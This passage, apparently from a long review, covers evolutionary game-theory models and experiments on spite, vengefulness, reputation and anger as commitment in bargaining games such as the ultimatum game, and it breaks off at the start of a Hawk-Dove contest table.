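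When such fixed actions can evolve alongside preferences, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no strategy in the externality game is evolutionarily stable. Two kinds of population are neutrally stable, a weaker condition in which newcomers may do as well as the residents but not better. In one, everyone always plays the action that two selfish players would choose. In the other, everyone has the other-regarding preferences derived above.

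Counting the effort of thinking breaks the tie, because working out a best response to each opponent presumably takes more time or energy than always doing the same thing. Among spiteful sellers, one who always brings 0.375 earns the same 0.094 without that effort, so this habit can spread. But once it is common, a seller who always brings 0.3125 earns 0.098 against it, and further improvements of this kind lead back to 1/3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if thinking lowers a player's payoff at all, always playing the selfish equilibrium action is the only stable strategy, so neither spite nor altruism survives in a single game.

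### What a habit costs when there are many games

People face many different games, and learning and applying a separate habit for each one takes effort. A single preference can guide behavior in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize each strategy for every separate number it needs. A player with fixed actions needs one number per game, unless the same action works in several, while a player with an other-regarding preference needs only α but receives a small extra penalty for thinking.

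In the simulations, populations of ten players played two versions of the externality game, which differed in κ, over thirty rounds. In each round, a player usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population and occasionally to a random strategy. When the penalty per number was high enough, the population nearly always ended up with a shared preference. Its sign and strength followed the values of κ, and α was close to zero when both games had weak externalities.

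A minority of strongly harmful encounters could make individuals spiteful in general. In one set of runs, which combined a strongly harmful game (κ = −0.75) with a weakly helpful one (κ = 0.05), spite evolved even when the harmful game made up a small share of encounters. Once that share reached about a tenth, further increases made little difference. Altruism evolved in the same way when the helpful game had the strong externality instead. When games with κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5 were equally common, mild altruism evolved.

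The results of these runs depend heavily on the assumed costs. In most of them, DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost of each number at 0.001 or 0.002 and the cost of thinking at 0.00001, at least a hundred times smaller. They chose the cost per number to be roughly the lowest at which preferences would win almost every time. They concede that the ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that the ability to reason is a one-time investment, whereas the cost of special-purpose habits recurs. That is plausible for animals with large brains and varied lives, but nobody has measured the ratio.

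Penalizing complexity can also keep a secret-handshake mutant from invading. This mutant imitates the residents when it meets them and cooperates with its own kind, which takes a more complex strategy than a fixed action or a single preference. If the added complexity lowers its fitness even slightly, the mutant does worse than the residents while it is rare, because it hardly ever meets another mutant. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action in a single game. They only conjecture that it holds for populations with other-regarding preferences in several games.

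Even in the proven case, the protection works only against small numbers of mutants. Two mutant sellers gain about 0.014 each by cooperating, so an extra cost of 0.001 would keep out scattered individuals but not a group that already made up more than about 7 percent of the population. Mutants could still take over if they arrived together or met each other more often than by chance.

### One preference for giving and for punishing

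Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, study what happens to vengefulness when the same preference guides play in more than one game. Their players sometimes meet in the full ultimatum game and sometimes in the dictator game, where the proposer divides the money and the other player has no say. The players have a taste for reciprocity, with strength ρ, so they want to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

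In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer that a responder is sure to accept rises with ρ, from 29 percent of the money when ρ is 1 to 41 percent when ρ is 4 and 45 percent when ρ is 8. Proposers know their opponent's ρ and offer just enough to avoid rejection, so responders with a higher ρ earn more. Selection therefore pushes ρ to the highest value that the model allows, and offers approach one half. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split, so a player who gives anything away earns less than one who keeps it all.

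Berninghaus and colleagues include a second trait, ε, which measures concern for an equal outcome when no one's intentions are at issue. In the dictator game, only the product ερ matters, and a player gives nothing when it is at most 1. Selection can therefore favor a very large ρ combined with a very small ε, which does well in both games. Such players react fiercely to unfair treatment but feel no obligation to treat a powerless person fairly.

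Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, find the same asymmetry in a model where players dislike unequal payoffs regardless of anyone's intentions. If the dislike of having less than others can evolve separately from the dislike of having more, players come to strongly dislike having less, but their dislike of having more stays too weak to affect behavior. They also model an ultimatum game with a third player who can neither propose nor reject. In the long run, the proposer and the responder split the money equally and the third player gets nothing.

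The results change if the two traits are linked, so that nobody can be very vengeful without also being somewhat generous. Suppose that ε cannot fall below 1/4. A player with ρ above 4 then gives money away in the dictator game, so whether a higher ρ is an advantage depends on how often each game occurs. According to Berninghaus and colleagues' formula, ρ stops rising at 4 unless ultimatum games make up more than about 89 percent of encounters. Below that threshold, proposers offer 41 percent in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. Above it, ρ rises to its ceiling and players split the money almost equally in both games.

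Güth and Napel find a threshold of about 80 percent when the same dislike of inequality guides behavior in both games. The threshold exists only if each further increase in inequality bothers proposers more than the last. If each increase bothers them less, offers settle at 25 percent in the ultimatum game and zero in the dictator game, whatever the mix of the two games. So the strength of the vengefulness that evolves depends on details of human motivation that these models must assume. But in both models, responders who will reject an unfair offer become common even when most encounters give them no chance to do so.

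## How visible vengefulness must be in order to pay

Vengefulness spread in the last section because proposers knew what each responder wanted. If a responder's taste for rejection is hidden, nobody makes him a better offer because of it, and he loses money whenever he rejects a low one. Most real cases fall between these extremes of full knowledge and none. Observability is how reliably others can tell an agent's disposition before they decide how to treat it. How much observability vengefulness needs depends on whether vengefulness is rare or already common.

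### Proposers who sometimes know

Suppose a proposer in the ten-unit game recognizes the responder's type with probability q. If she recognizes it, she offers 5 to a rejecter and 2 to an accepter. Otherwise, she makes the offer that earns her the most on average, which is 2 if less than 3/8 of responders are rejecters and 5 if more are.

| Share of rejecters | A rejecter earns | An accepter earns | Rejecters gain ground if |
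|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/8 | 5q | 2 | q is above 2/5 |
| Above 3/8 | 5 | 5 − 3q | q is above 0 |

A rare rejecter gets 5 from proposers who recognize him and nothing from the rest, so to do better than an accepter he must be recognized in more than two out of five encounters. Once rejecters are common, proposers who cannot tell the types apart offer 5 to everyone. Recognition then matters only because it lets proposers identify accepters and offer them less, so even a little of it leaves accepters worse off than rejecters.

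When q is between 0 and 2/5, the outcome therefore depends on the share of responders who are rejecters at the start. If q is 0.2, a rare rejecter earns 1 while an accepter earns 2, so rejecters soon disappear. If half the responders are rejecters at the same q, rejecters earn 5 and accepters earn 4.4, so rejecters take over.

Mistakes raise both thresholds. Let m be the chance that a proposer who means to offer 5 offers 2 instead. After such a slip, a rejecter gets nothing, while an accepter would keep the 2 units. When rejecters are common, they earn 5(1 − m) on average and stay ahead only if q exceeds 2m / [3(1 − m)]. If m is 10 percent, this threshold is about 7 percent, and rare rejecters would need to be recognized about 44 percent of the time instead of 40.

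### When nobody can see preferences

When q is zero, selection acts on preferences that nobody can observe. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2001 that a stable population must then play a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the same year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo concluded that in large populations with hidden preferences, selection favors people who care only about their own payoff.

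Ely and Yilankaya's result does not by itself rule out hidden rejecters, because a plan to reject an offer of 2 can be part of a Nash equilibrium. But selection starts to work against these responders once they receive low offers.

The 2007 paper by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, which showed that visible preferences lead to efficient outcomes, also covers partly visible preferences. For outcomes in which everyone plays a single action, its conclusions for perfect visibility still hold when visibility is almost perfect, and its conclusions for hidden preferences mostly hold when there is almost no visibility. The exception is that a wasteful equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable with even the slightest visibility. This does not help a rare rejecter in the ten-unit game, because the low-offer outcome there is unfair but wastes nothing.

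### Anonymous punishment in small groups

In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) found a case where punishing is an advantage even though players know only how many people in the group are vengeful, not which ones. Everyone plays everyone else in both roles.

Suppose four people play the ten-unit game. If they all offer 2 and accept 2, each earns 30 in total, 24 as proposer and 6 as responder. If one of them becomes a rejecter, he turns down three offers and his total falls to 24. But each of the other three loses the 8 units she would have kept from her offer to him, so her total falls to 22. Everyone is worse off, but the rejecter loses the least, so selection favors him. When three of the four are rejecters, everyone does best by offering 5, and they all earn 30 again.

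In a group of N, a rejecter gives up 2(N − 1) by refusing and makes each of the others lose 8. He earns more than the others only if N is below 5. In a group of six, he would earn 40 and the others 42. The limit is higher when the low offer is smaller, because he gives up less by refusing and the proposer loses more. In general, N must be less than the total divided by the low offer, so an offer of 1 percent would allow groups of up to 99.

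The total population can still be large. Huck and Oechssler let groups grow until they reach a maximum size and then split. If that size is below the limit, fair offers prevail almost all the time in the long run, as long as mutations are rare. If groups can grow past the limit, some may end up making fair offers and others low ones.

This mechanism is closer to spite than to deterrence, since the rejecter gains only by comparison with people he has harmed. It also depends on proposers being able to adjust their offers. When Huck and Oechssler replaced preferences with fixed strategies, low offers prevailed instead. With preferences, one vengeful mutant in a small group is enough to raise offers, because his type spreads and proposers adjust as soon as higher offers earn them more. With fixed strategies, fair offers must also arise by mutation, and meanwhile a population of fair players who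 reject low offers can drift toward accepting them.

### Vengefulness that others see imperfectly

In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2006) interpret the earlier literature as showing that, in large populations, vengefulness survives if others can observe it and dies out if they cannot. The published version, *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009), analyzes what happens when others can observe vengefulness only imperfectly and people can be vengeful to any degree.

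In their game, the first player can opt out, which leaves both players with 0, or trust the second player. If he cooperates, each gets 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1, but she can then give up more of her payoff to harm him. Each unit of harm reduces her payoff by c, and her vengefulness v is the total amount she will give up. He therefore gets 2 − v/c from betraying her, which is less than the 1 he gets from cooperating if v is greater than c.

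Players make two kinds of error. With probability e, a player does the opposite of what he or she intended, and with probability a, the second player misjudges whether the first is vengeful. In the main example, c is 0.5, vengeful players have a v of 2, e is 5 percent and a is 10 percent. A second player who betrays a vengeful player therefore loses 4 units.

When vengeful players are uncommon, there is an equilibrium in which only they offer trust, and second players cooperate only with people who look vengeful. Vengeful players then earn 0.418 on average and unvengeful players −0.036, so vengefulness spreads. When more than 75 percent of players are vengeful, second players cooperate even with people who look unvengeful, and everybody offers trust. Unvengeful players then earn 0.855 and vengeful players only 0.760, because vengeful players still lose some of their payoff by punishing partners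 who betrayed them by accident.

The two pressures meet at 75 percent, where a first player who looks harmless is really vengeful one time in four. By betraying her, the second player gains 1 but runs a one-in-four risk of losing 4, so he is indifferent between betraying and cooperating. By Friedman and Singh's formulas, the two types earn the same if second players go by appearances about 8 percent of the time and otherwise cooperate with everyone, which is enough to offset what the vengeful type loses by punishing accidents.

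This still takes the degree of vengefulness as given. A more vengeful player is easier to recognize, which brings her more cooperation, but she spends more each time someone betrays her. Friedman and Singh assume that the chance of misjudging her is

a = ½ × exp(−kv²)

where k measures how sharply people perceive vengefulness. At v = 0 the second player might as well toss a coin. For a wide range of values, they prove that there is exactly one long-run equilibrium with cooperation, and that it contains both vengeful and unvengeful players. Neither type can gain by becoming more or less vengeful.

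With k at 0.5 and the other values as before, their formulas give a v of about 1.4. About 71 percent of players are vengeful, and others misjudge them 19 percent of the time. With much poorer perception (k = 0.1), v rises to about 4.5 and misjudgments fall to 7 percent. Better perception therefore leads to milder vengefulness, and milder types are harder to tell from harmless ones.

The equilibrium requires behavioral errors to stay below about 23 percent when k is 0.5 and below about 13 percent when k is 0.1. It may not exist if misjudgments become rarer only slowly as vengefulness increases. Friedman and Singh have not proved that a population would return to the equilibrium after a disturbance, though simulated populations that start nearby seem to return to it on average. The second player must also perceive the first player's temperament directly, because both types decide to trust him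 and he cannot infer her type from that decision.

A population with no vengeful players is also always an equilibrium, and it is hard to leave because a v below c deters no one but still lowers the avenger's payoff whenever a betrayal occurs. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, suggest that vengefulness could start among people who meet repeatedly. In repeated encounters, a second player who betrays his partner also loses her future cooperation. If he values the next encounter at δ times the present one, he cooperates when δ is above (c − v)/(2c − v). With c at 0.5, raising v from 0 to 0.25 lowers the required δ from 1/2 to 1/3, so even weak vengefulness secures some cooperation that would not otherwise occur.

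### Mimics

If looking vengeful brings better treatment, the most successful player is one who looks vengeful and isn't. Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem. Monarch butterflies are toxic because of the milkweed they feed on, and birds learn to avoid their markings. Viceroy butterflies have nearly the same markings and, on this account, get the protection without the toxic diet. (Friedman and Singh note that viceroys might also evolve to be unpalatable, and call the field evidence inconclusive.)

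In the ten-unit game, a mimic, meaning an accepter who looks like a rejecter, earns 5 − 3m when rejecters are common, while a real rejecter earns 5 − 5m. The mimic earns 2m more because it accepts the low offers that proposers make by mistake. Mimics therefore become more common among the responders who look like rejecters. Proposers keep offering these responders 5 until mimics make up 5/8 of them. Beyond that point, proposers earn more by making low offers, which give a mimic 2 and a real rejecter nothing. Real rejecters then become even rarer, and looking like one no longer protects a responder from low offers.

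A display that lowers mimics' payoffs by more than 2m, without lowering those of real rejecters, would prevent this. If proposers slip one time in ten (m = 0.1), the reduction only has to be just over 0.2 units. If proposers hardly ever slip, real rejecters hardly ever have to reject an offer, and an even smaller reduction is enough.

Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin modeled deception more generally in 2019. In their model, people differ in preferences and cognitive sophistication. Sophistication has a cost, but in some encounters it lets people deceive less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and intentions. In all other encounters, both sides see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost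 of deception. A visible disposition can therefore keep its value even when deception is possible, as long as that cost is high enough.

Friedman and Singh consider three defenses against people who fake vengefulness. Vengeful people can use signals that are hard to fake, such as painful tattoos. They can also keep changing their signals as others copy them, or punish the mimics, as when members of a high caste punish people of lower castes who adopt their dress. Within a small group, frequent contact soon reveals who is vengeful. With outsiders, a person may have to rely on the group's reputation, so each member is tempted to benefit from it while leaving the punishing to others. Friedman and Singh propose that groups counter this by lowering the status of members who are less vengeful than the group expects. In their 2009 paper, they still regard the problem as unsolved for large populations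 without such groups.

### A reputation for rejecting

A record of past behavior is harder to fake than an appearance, because a responder has to turn down money to create it. Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund modeled this in 2000. *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (Van Schoor, 2025) describes the simpler version of their model, in which proposers make either high or low offers. A proposer who normally makes high offers may learn that a responder accepts low ones and offer him less. Responders therefore have a reason to reject low offers, and a population of fair proposers and demanding responders is stable. A population in which proposers make low offers and responders accept them is also stable. Nowak, Page and Sigmund also simulated 100 individuals who could observe which offers others had accepted.

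The simpler version assumes that proposers can find out who accepts low offers, but if everyone makes high offers, nobody has a chance to accept a low one. Van Schoor therefore makes this information depend on what players do. Two players divide 4 units, and the proposer offers either 2 or 1. Before making an offer, the proposer samples the responder's past encounters and has a fixed chance of observing the outcome of each.

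Suppose first that proposers use this information only to exploit responders they have seen accepting 1. If every proposer normally offers 2, proposers never see how responders treat an offer of 1, and responders who would accept it can spread by drift. A small mutation rate solves the problem by producing a few low offers. In one run, proposers sampled four encounters and had a 20 percent chance of observing each. They recognized a responder who would accept 1 only 1.3 percent of the time, yet the population kept making high offers. About 44 percent of responders would have accepted a low offer, because rejecters earned only slightly more than accepters and mutation kept producing new accepters.

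The same information has almost no effect in a population that starts with low offers. In another run, low offers persisted even though proposers recognized accepters 97 percent of the time. A responder who began to reject gained nothing, because proposers made low offers to anyone they knew nothing about.

Rejecting low offers helps a responder only if proposers who have seen him reject one will offer him more. With such proposers, rejecting is advantageous in van Schoor's game if they recognize rejecters more than half the time. But a recognized rejecter receives a high offer, so he cannot show that he would reject a low one. If high offers become general, proposers no longer see rejections, accepting low offers becomes safe again, and proposers go back to making them.

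The population can settle between these extremes. In a run where proposers saw exactly one past encounter, almost 99 percent of them made low offers unless they knew the responder to be a rejecter, and about a third of responders rejected low offers. Unlike a threat that deters everyone, this arrangement depends on responders continuing to reject offers. Van Schoor finds that the two kinds of reputation complement each other and together can lead to fairly equal offers, even in a population that started without such offers.

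The two halves of the q calculation depend on these two kinds of knowledge. Rare rejecters spread only if proposers recognize them and pay them more, while common rejecters persist because proposers recognize accepters and pay them less. The calculation treats q as constant, but a population that makes mostly fair offers produces little evidence of who would reject or accept a low one. Visible signs of temperament, such as an angry face, don't require low offers to be seen, but they are easier to fake than a history of refusing money.

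## Anger and revenge as commitments in human beings

Many people who turn down a low offer do so because it makes them angry. Schelling (1960, 1978) explored how a person can gain from being bound to an action he would later like to abandon. The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank (1987, 1988) proposed that emotions can bind people in this way. People hesitate to take advantage of someone who might lose his temper, so a quick temper can benefit a person even though he ends up worse off each time he acts on it.

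### What the argument needs from anger

Anger might serve this purpose because it changes what a person wants at the moment of acting, is hard to switch on or off at will, and is visible to others. The change in wants is essential to the argument, because a responder who looked angry but still wanted only money would take the 2 units.

The change can be temporary and limited. Friedman and Singh describe a vengeful person as selfish until somebody betrays her. After a betrayal, she gets v × ln(h) in satisfaction from doing h units of harm, and each unit lowers her own payoff by c. She adds harm until the satisfaction from another unit would no longer exceed c, which happens at h = v/c. If c rises fivefold, she does a fifth of the harm. An angry person can therefore retaliate less when she loses more by it and still be committed, as long as she prefers to retaliate at the stakes that actually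 arise.

It is just as important that people cannot easily switch anger off. A responder who could calm himself at will would do so when the low offer arrived, and a proposer who knew this would not fear his temper. The ability to switch anger on at will matters only if others judge people by their looks rather than their record, because people who would not retaliate could then fake an angry face.

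Anger does not have to show in the face to deter others. They must know about a person's disposition to anger before they act, but they could learn of it from reputation or acquaintance. An angry expression that appears after a low offer comes too late to change it. To deter the offer, a responder must either look angry in advance or have some lasting sign of how he would react.

### Angry faces and offers

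Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether anger shown in advance makes a demand more believable. The study had 870 online participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. Proposers in an ultimatum game saw a film clip of a responder with an angry or neutral expression and a written demand for either half or 70 percent of the money. The angry expression raised offers when the responder demanded 70 percent but made no difference when the responder demanded half. This fits the commitment argument, since proposers can easily believe that a responder will insist on an even split but need more convincing that one will hold out for 70 percent.

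However, the responders in the clips were actors who made no decisions. The experiment therefore shows that proposers concede more to responders who look angry, but it did not test whether people who look angry reject more offers, and a bluffer with the same expression would have done equally well.

Angry faces might also work by making people look strong. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) argue that selection shaped the muscle movements of the anger face to display strength, whereas the most common view is that the face is an arbitrary signal of aggressive intent. A strong person's threat may be credible because he risks little by fighting, in which case he would need no commitment. Strength could not have helped anyone in an online bargaining game, although proposers may have reacted to it out of habit. In another ultimatum experiment, run by Jaschke and colleagues in 2013, dominant-looking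 responders were willing to accept smaller offers than others, and proposers did not treat them noticeably differently.

### Predicting who will reject

In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) looked for a lasting sign of readiness to retaliate that observers could see before any provocation. They photographed and filmed 131 responders at a Dutch university before telling them what game they would play. Each responder then faced a proposer who could offer them either 5 or 2 of 9 euros and keep the rest. All 62 responders who were offered 5 euros accepted, while 20 of the 69 who were offered 2 euros refused.

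In a different city, 304 observers saw pairs of these responders, one who had rejected the low offer and one who had accepted it, and tried to pick out the rejecter. They earned 5 euros for each correct answer in four randomly chosen pairs. With photos, they were right almost 55 percent of the time, which is significantly better than guessing. With short silent videos, they were right 51.7 percent of the time, not a significant improvement over guessing. The abstract of the published version of *Predictably Angry* (2018) reports only the photo result, which it describes as 10 percent better than guessing.

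Software rated the expressions of some responders while they were deciding, and observers did best with the angriest quarter of rejecters, judging them correctly about 60 percent of the time. Responders with less symmetrical faces were more likely to get angry and to reject, but observers did not make full use of this information. Picking the more asymmetrical face in each pair would have given the right answer 69 percent of the time, although that figure is based on only 20 rejecters and could easily be lower in a new sample.

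Observers who knew the answer for one pair in ten and guessed the rest would be right 55 percent of the time. That 10 percent recognition rate is far below the 40 percent that a rare rejecter needed in the ten-unit game, but above the roughly 7 percent that was enough once rejecters were common. Telling two strangers apart by their photos is not quite the same task, but the comparison suggests that faces alone could help preserve a taste for rejection that was already common and could hardly have helped a rare one spread.

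Rejecters were not common in this experiment. A proposer who offered 2 euros kept 7 if the responder accepted, and 49 of 69 responders did, so the low offer earned about 4.97 euros on average. An offer of 5 euros always earned the proposer 4. A proposer who cared only about money and could not tell the responders apart should therefore have offered 2 euros. Outside the laboratory, people know far more about a neighbor or a colleague than they could learn from a photo.

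Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people who tend to have positive feelings and seldom have negative ones rejected more unfair offers. Anger at a particular insult is evidently different from general bad temper, so a proposer who worried only about provoking bad-tempered people would often misjudge who would retaliate.

### When rejection cannot hurt the proposer

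If people reject unfair offers to deter greed or to make greedy proposers suffer, they should accept those offers when rejection does neither. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in 2009 with an "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer loses his own share while the proposer keeps hers. Between 30 and 40 percent of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where the proposer never learned of the rejection. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this, because rejection in these games increases the inequality between the two players.

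Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger commits people to act consistently even when nothing is at stake except their own money. Private rejection looks like the result of an emotion that is hard to switch off, but a habit learned in other situations would also produce it, so the finding does not by itself favor the commitment account. The drop in rejections from 60–70 percent to 30–40 percent also suggests that about half of ordinary rejections depend on their effect on the proposer.

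*Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) reviews an experiment where this dependence is stronger. A proposer made one offer to several responders, and if more than one accepted, chance decided which of them got the money. The proposer lost her share only if everyone rejected. A single responder rejected an offer of 20 percent with probability 0.8. With five responders, each rejected it with probability only 0.15, even though rejecting meant giving up less money on average, since someone who accepted might not get the money anyway. Responders who expected all the others to reject were as likely to reject as a single responder. The average share offered fell from roughly 40 percent with one responder to about 15 percent with five.

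People also take less revenge when it costs more. In another experiment that Fehr and Henrich describe, players could pay to punish or reward a partner after seeing how well the partner had cooperated. When the experimenters made this five times as expensive, players immediately punished and rewarded less, before they could have learned from experience. Their partners foresaw this and cooperated less. These results fit Friedman and Singh's formula, in which people weigh their anger against the cost of revenge, better than they fit the idea that anger is an uncontrollable impulse.

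Whether people take revenge varies more with what they would lose by it than with how well it would deter. Jackson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that revenge often fails to track deterrence. In a repeated game that Dreber and colleagues studied in 2008, for example, players could already deter defection by withdrawing their own cooperation, but some paid extra to inflict further harm and did worse as a result. The commitment argument allows for such useless revenge, because selection only has to favor the disposition to retaliate on average. The argument is therefore hard to refute with examples of useless revenge, which are not evidence for it either.

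### Why kinship and repetition may not be enough

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) make the broadest case for the argument in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. They point out that most theories of human cooperation try to explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. These theories rely mainly on repeated encounters or on population structure, meaning that people interact more with relatives or with others like themselves. Akdeniz and van Veelen think it more useful to ask why people depart from backward induction in games where players move in turn.

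Population structure tends to produce a fixed concern for another person's payoff. By Hamilton's rule, a helpful act spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. The same r applies whatever the recipient has done. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 units in the ultimatum game gives up 2 units to take 8 from the proposer, so the weight he puts on her payoff must be below −1/4. But people also return money in the trust game, where one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Returning one unit gives the other player one unit, so it requires a positive weight, and a weight of at least 1 if money is worth the same to both. A fixed weight therefore cannot explain both rejecting low offers and returning money.

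Behavior also depends on whether the other person chose the outcome. Blount found in 1995 that responders reject fewer low offers when a computer generates them. In a 2004 experiment by Cox, people returned more money to someone who had chosen to trust them than to someone who had played no part in giving them the same sum. We would expect this pattern from a disposition that evolved to influence other people's choices.

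A comparison with other apes supports the same conclusion. Relatedness within groups of human hunter-gatherers is similar to that among chimpanzees or gorillas, and apes also meet the same individuals repeatedly. Yet chimpanzees do not reject unfair offers as people do. Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute the difference to how humans make a living, because planning ahead and dividing up work create many chances to exploit a partner who has already done his part. Humans are also unusually good at working out what others want and expect. A proposer without this ability could not anticipate a responder's anger, so that anger could not influence her offer.

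The same mechanism can support promises. In a 2004 experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which then became 100, and the other player proposed how to divide the 100. Investors who could threaten to reject low offers got better offers and were more willing to invest. Investment rose further when the other player could promise a fair division, and people kept these promises.

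A commitment does not have to benefit anyone but the person who makes it. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that fail to pay enough protection money. His readiness to destroy them brings him money but makes everyone else poorer. A disposition that evolved because it extracts better offers could explain his behavior, whereas a general taste for fairness would not.

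Akdeniz and van Veelen's case is weakest on how people manage to commit at all. They set this question aside and infer from people's behavior that evolution has found a way. But rival theories try to explain the same behavior without commitment, so the behavior alone cannot show which explanation is right. They also accept that responders who fake commitment are a problem, and they expect an endless struggle between proposers, committed responders and fakers. And when proposers can choose whom to deal with, they should prefer responders who rejected less in the past, so a responder known for his temper can lose partners as well as get better offers. A reputation for keeping promises does not have this drawback.

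### A rule for repeated dealings

Revenge against a stranger could also be a misapplied habit, one that is useful among people who will meet again. If nearly all encounters in the human past were between such people, natural selection might never have given people a separate response for single encounters. Andrew Delton and colleagues defended an account of this kind in 2011 to explain generosity toward strangers, and it extends naturally to revenge.

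In the ten-unit game, even a small chance of meeting the proposer again might make it worthwhile to reject a low offer. Suppose a proposer who comes back will come back five times, and rejecting her first low offer raises her later offers from 2 units to 5. Rejection gives up 2 units now and gains 15 if she returns, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of her returning is above 2/15, or about 13 percent. A responder who could never be sure that an encounter was the only one might do well to reject every low offer.

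But Akdeniz and van Veelen object that an agent could do better by behaving selfishly at first and changing only once the game turned out to be repeated. In the example, a responder could accept the first 2 units and reject a low offer only if the proposer came back. Rejecting at once gives up a certain 2 units to receive 5 instead of 0 at the second meeting, so it is better than waiting only if the chance that the proposer returns is above 2/5. The habit is therefore an advantage only if repeated encounters are fairly likely, or if accepting once would spoil the responder's reputation.

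Fehr and Henrich also argue that people are too good at telling when their reputation is at stake for retaliation in other situations to be a simple mistake. In one experiment, responders played ten rounds, each against a different proposer, under two conditions. Proposers saw all of the responders' past behavior in one condition and none of it in the other. When proposers could see this history, 82 percent of responders immediately raised the lowest offer they would accept, and nobody lowered it significantly. Some of this was surely bluffing. But responders also rejected low offers when later proposers could not find out, and someone who was only bluffing would have accepted those offers.

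This result shows that people don't follow a rule that ignores circumstances. It doesn't rule out a lingering suspicion that any encounter might matter later, because making a reputation certain would strengthen that suspicion. Fehr and Henrich therefore cite a survey of 120 people who had just played anonymous games with changing partners. Ninety-six percent said they believed that their partners really were new and that nobody would learn who they were. But the survey measured conscious beliefs, and an evolved emotion might not depend on them. In another survey, about 80 percent of 172 students expected to be much angrier at a long-term partner who cheated them than at a stranger who did. Fehr and Henrich use this to argue that emotions can distinguish between the two, but anger would also be strongest toward long-term partners if it had evolved mainly for repeated dealings.

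They also reply that a selfish person in the past would have benefited from cooperating only if another meeting was likely enough. Suppose that two people get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while someone who defects alone gets 7. Even if any defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worthwhile only when the probability of another round is above 2/5. People who often met others on both sides of such a threshold would have gained by telling which side they were on, and someone who could recognize that a probability of 0.3 was too low should also have recognized that zero was too low.

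Hunter-gatherers seem to have met many strangers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, adults with grown children had around 24 long-term trading partners each. Visiting them meant traveling across an area of at least 10,000 square kilometers, where they could easily encounter more than a thousand people. Aboriginal Australian groups had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp, and they usually killed strangers who did not perform them. These cases make it unlikely that one-time encounters were too rare to matter, though Fehr and Henrich acknowledge they have no systematic evidence about the distant past.

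### Norms that help the group

Fehr and Henrich prefer to explain punishment by cultural group selection, in which customs spread because the groups that follow them do better than others. People tend to copy the majority around them, so groups can keep different customs even when individuals move between them. A group that punishes cheats may cooperate better than one that doesn't and survive wars or famines that destroy the other, or other groups may copy its custom of punishing.

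The theory still has to explain why people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do not take over within each group. Part of the answer is that punishers lose little once punishing is common, because they rarely have to do it, just as people who reject unfair offers lose little when most offers are fair. Cooperators, by contrast, give something up no matter how common cooperation is. In simulations by Boyd and colleagues, competition between groups could therefore maintain punishment even in large groups, and punishment maintained cooperation. A little conformity also helps, because a punisher's disadvantage can become so small that the tendency to copy the majority outweighs it.

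This explanation suits punishment that protects a common good better than it suits rejection in the ultimatum game, where the players only divide a fixed sum. A norm of equal division might still help a group if resources are worth more to those who have less. But Kagel and colleagues found in 1996 that people do not follow the norm this would require. Their players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. An efficient norm would have given more chips to the player who valued them more, but the player who valued them less received more.

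The two accounts differ most clearly about who benefits. If punishment evolved through competition between groups, it benefits whoever in the group meets the offender next. If it evolved as a commitment, it benefits the punisher, or those the punisher protects, because others expect punishment and so treat them better. In 2006, Bernhard and colleagues studied outsiders who could pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. Punishment depended on whether the victim belonged to the punisher's own group. Akdeniz and van Veelen interpret this as a sign of commitment to defend one's fellows, since punishment meant to improve the offender's future behavior toward the group should have depended on the offender's group as well.

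The best test would measure whether people who really are committed to rejecting low offers earn more when others can find out about that commitment. Most experiments hide the players' identities and histories, so their results can show only the losses from commitment. But showing proposers a responder's history gives uncommitted responders a reason to bluff. An experiment would have to measure each responder's behavior in private first, and then let proposers who knew him or could see that record decide what to offer.

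## Evolutionarily stable fighting and overspending in contests

Escalating a conflict can benefit the one who escalates, either because others give way or because it hurts rivals more. Contests over a prize can involve both, and biologists began to model them to explain why animals show so much restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack an opponent who exposes his unprotected side. The usual explanation was that restraint protects the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) looked instead for an advantage to the individual, and explained restraint partly by the risk of retaliation.

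### Hawks and Doves

The simplest model has two strategies. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. The prize is worth V and an injury costs C. Two Hawks are equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves average V/2 each. With V = 10 and C = 25, the player named on the left earns:

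| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
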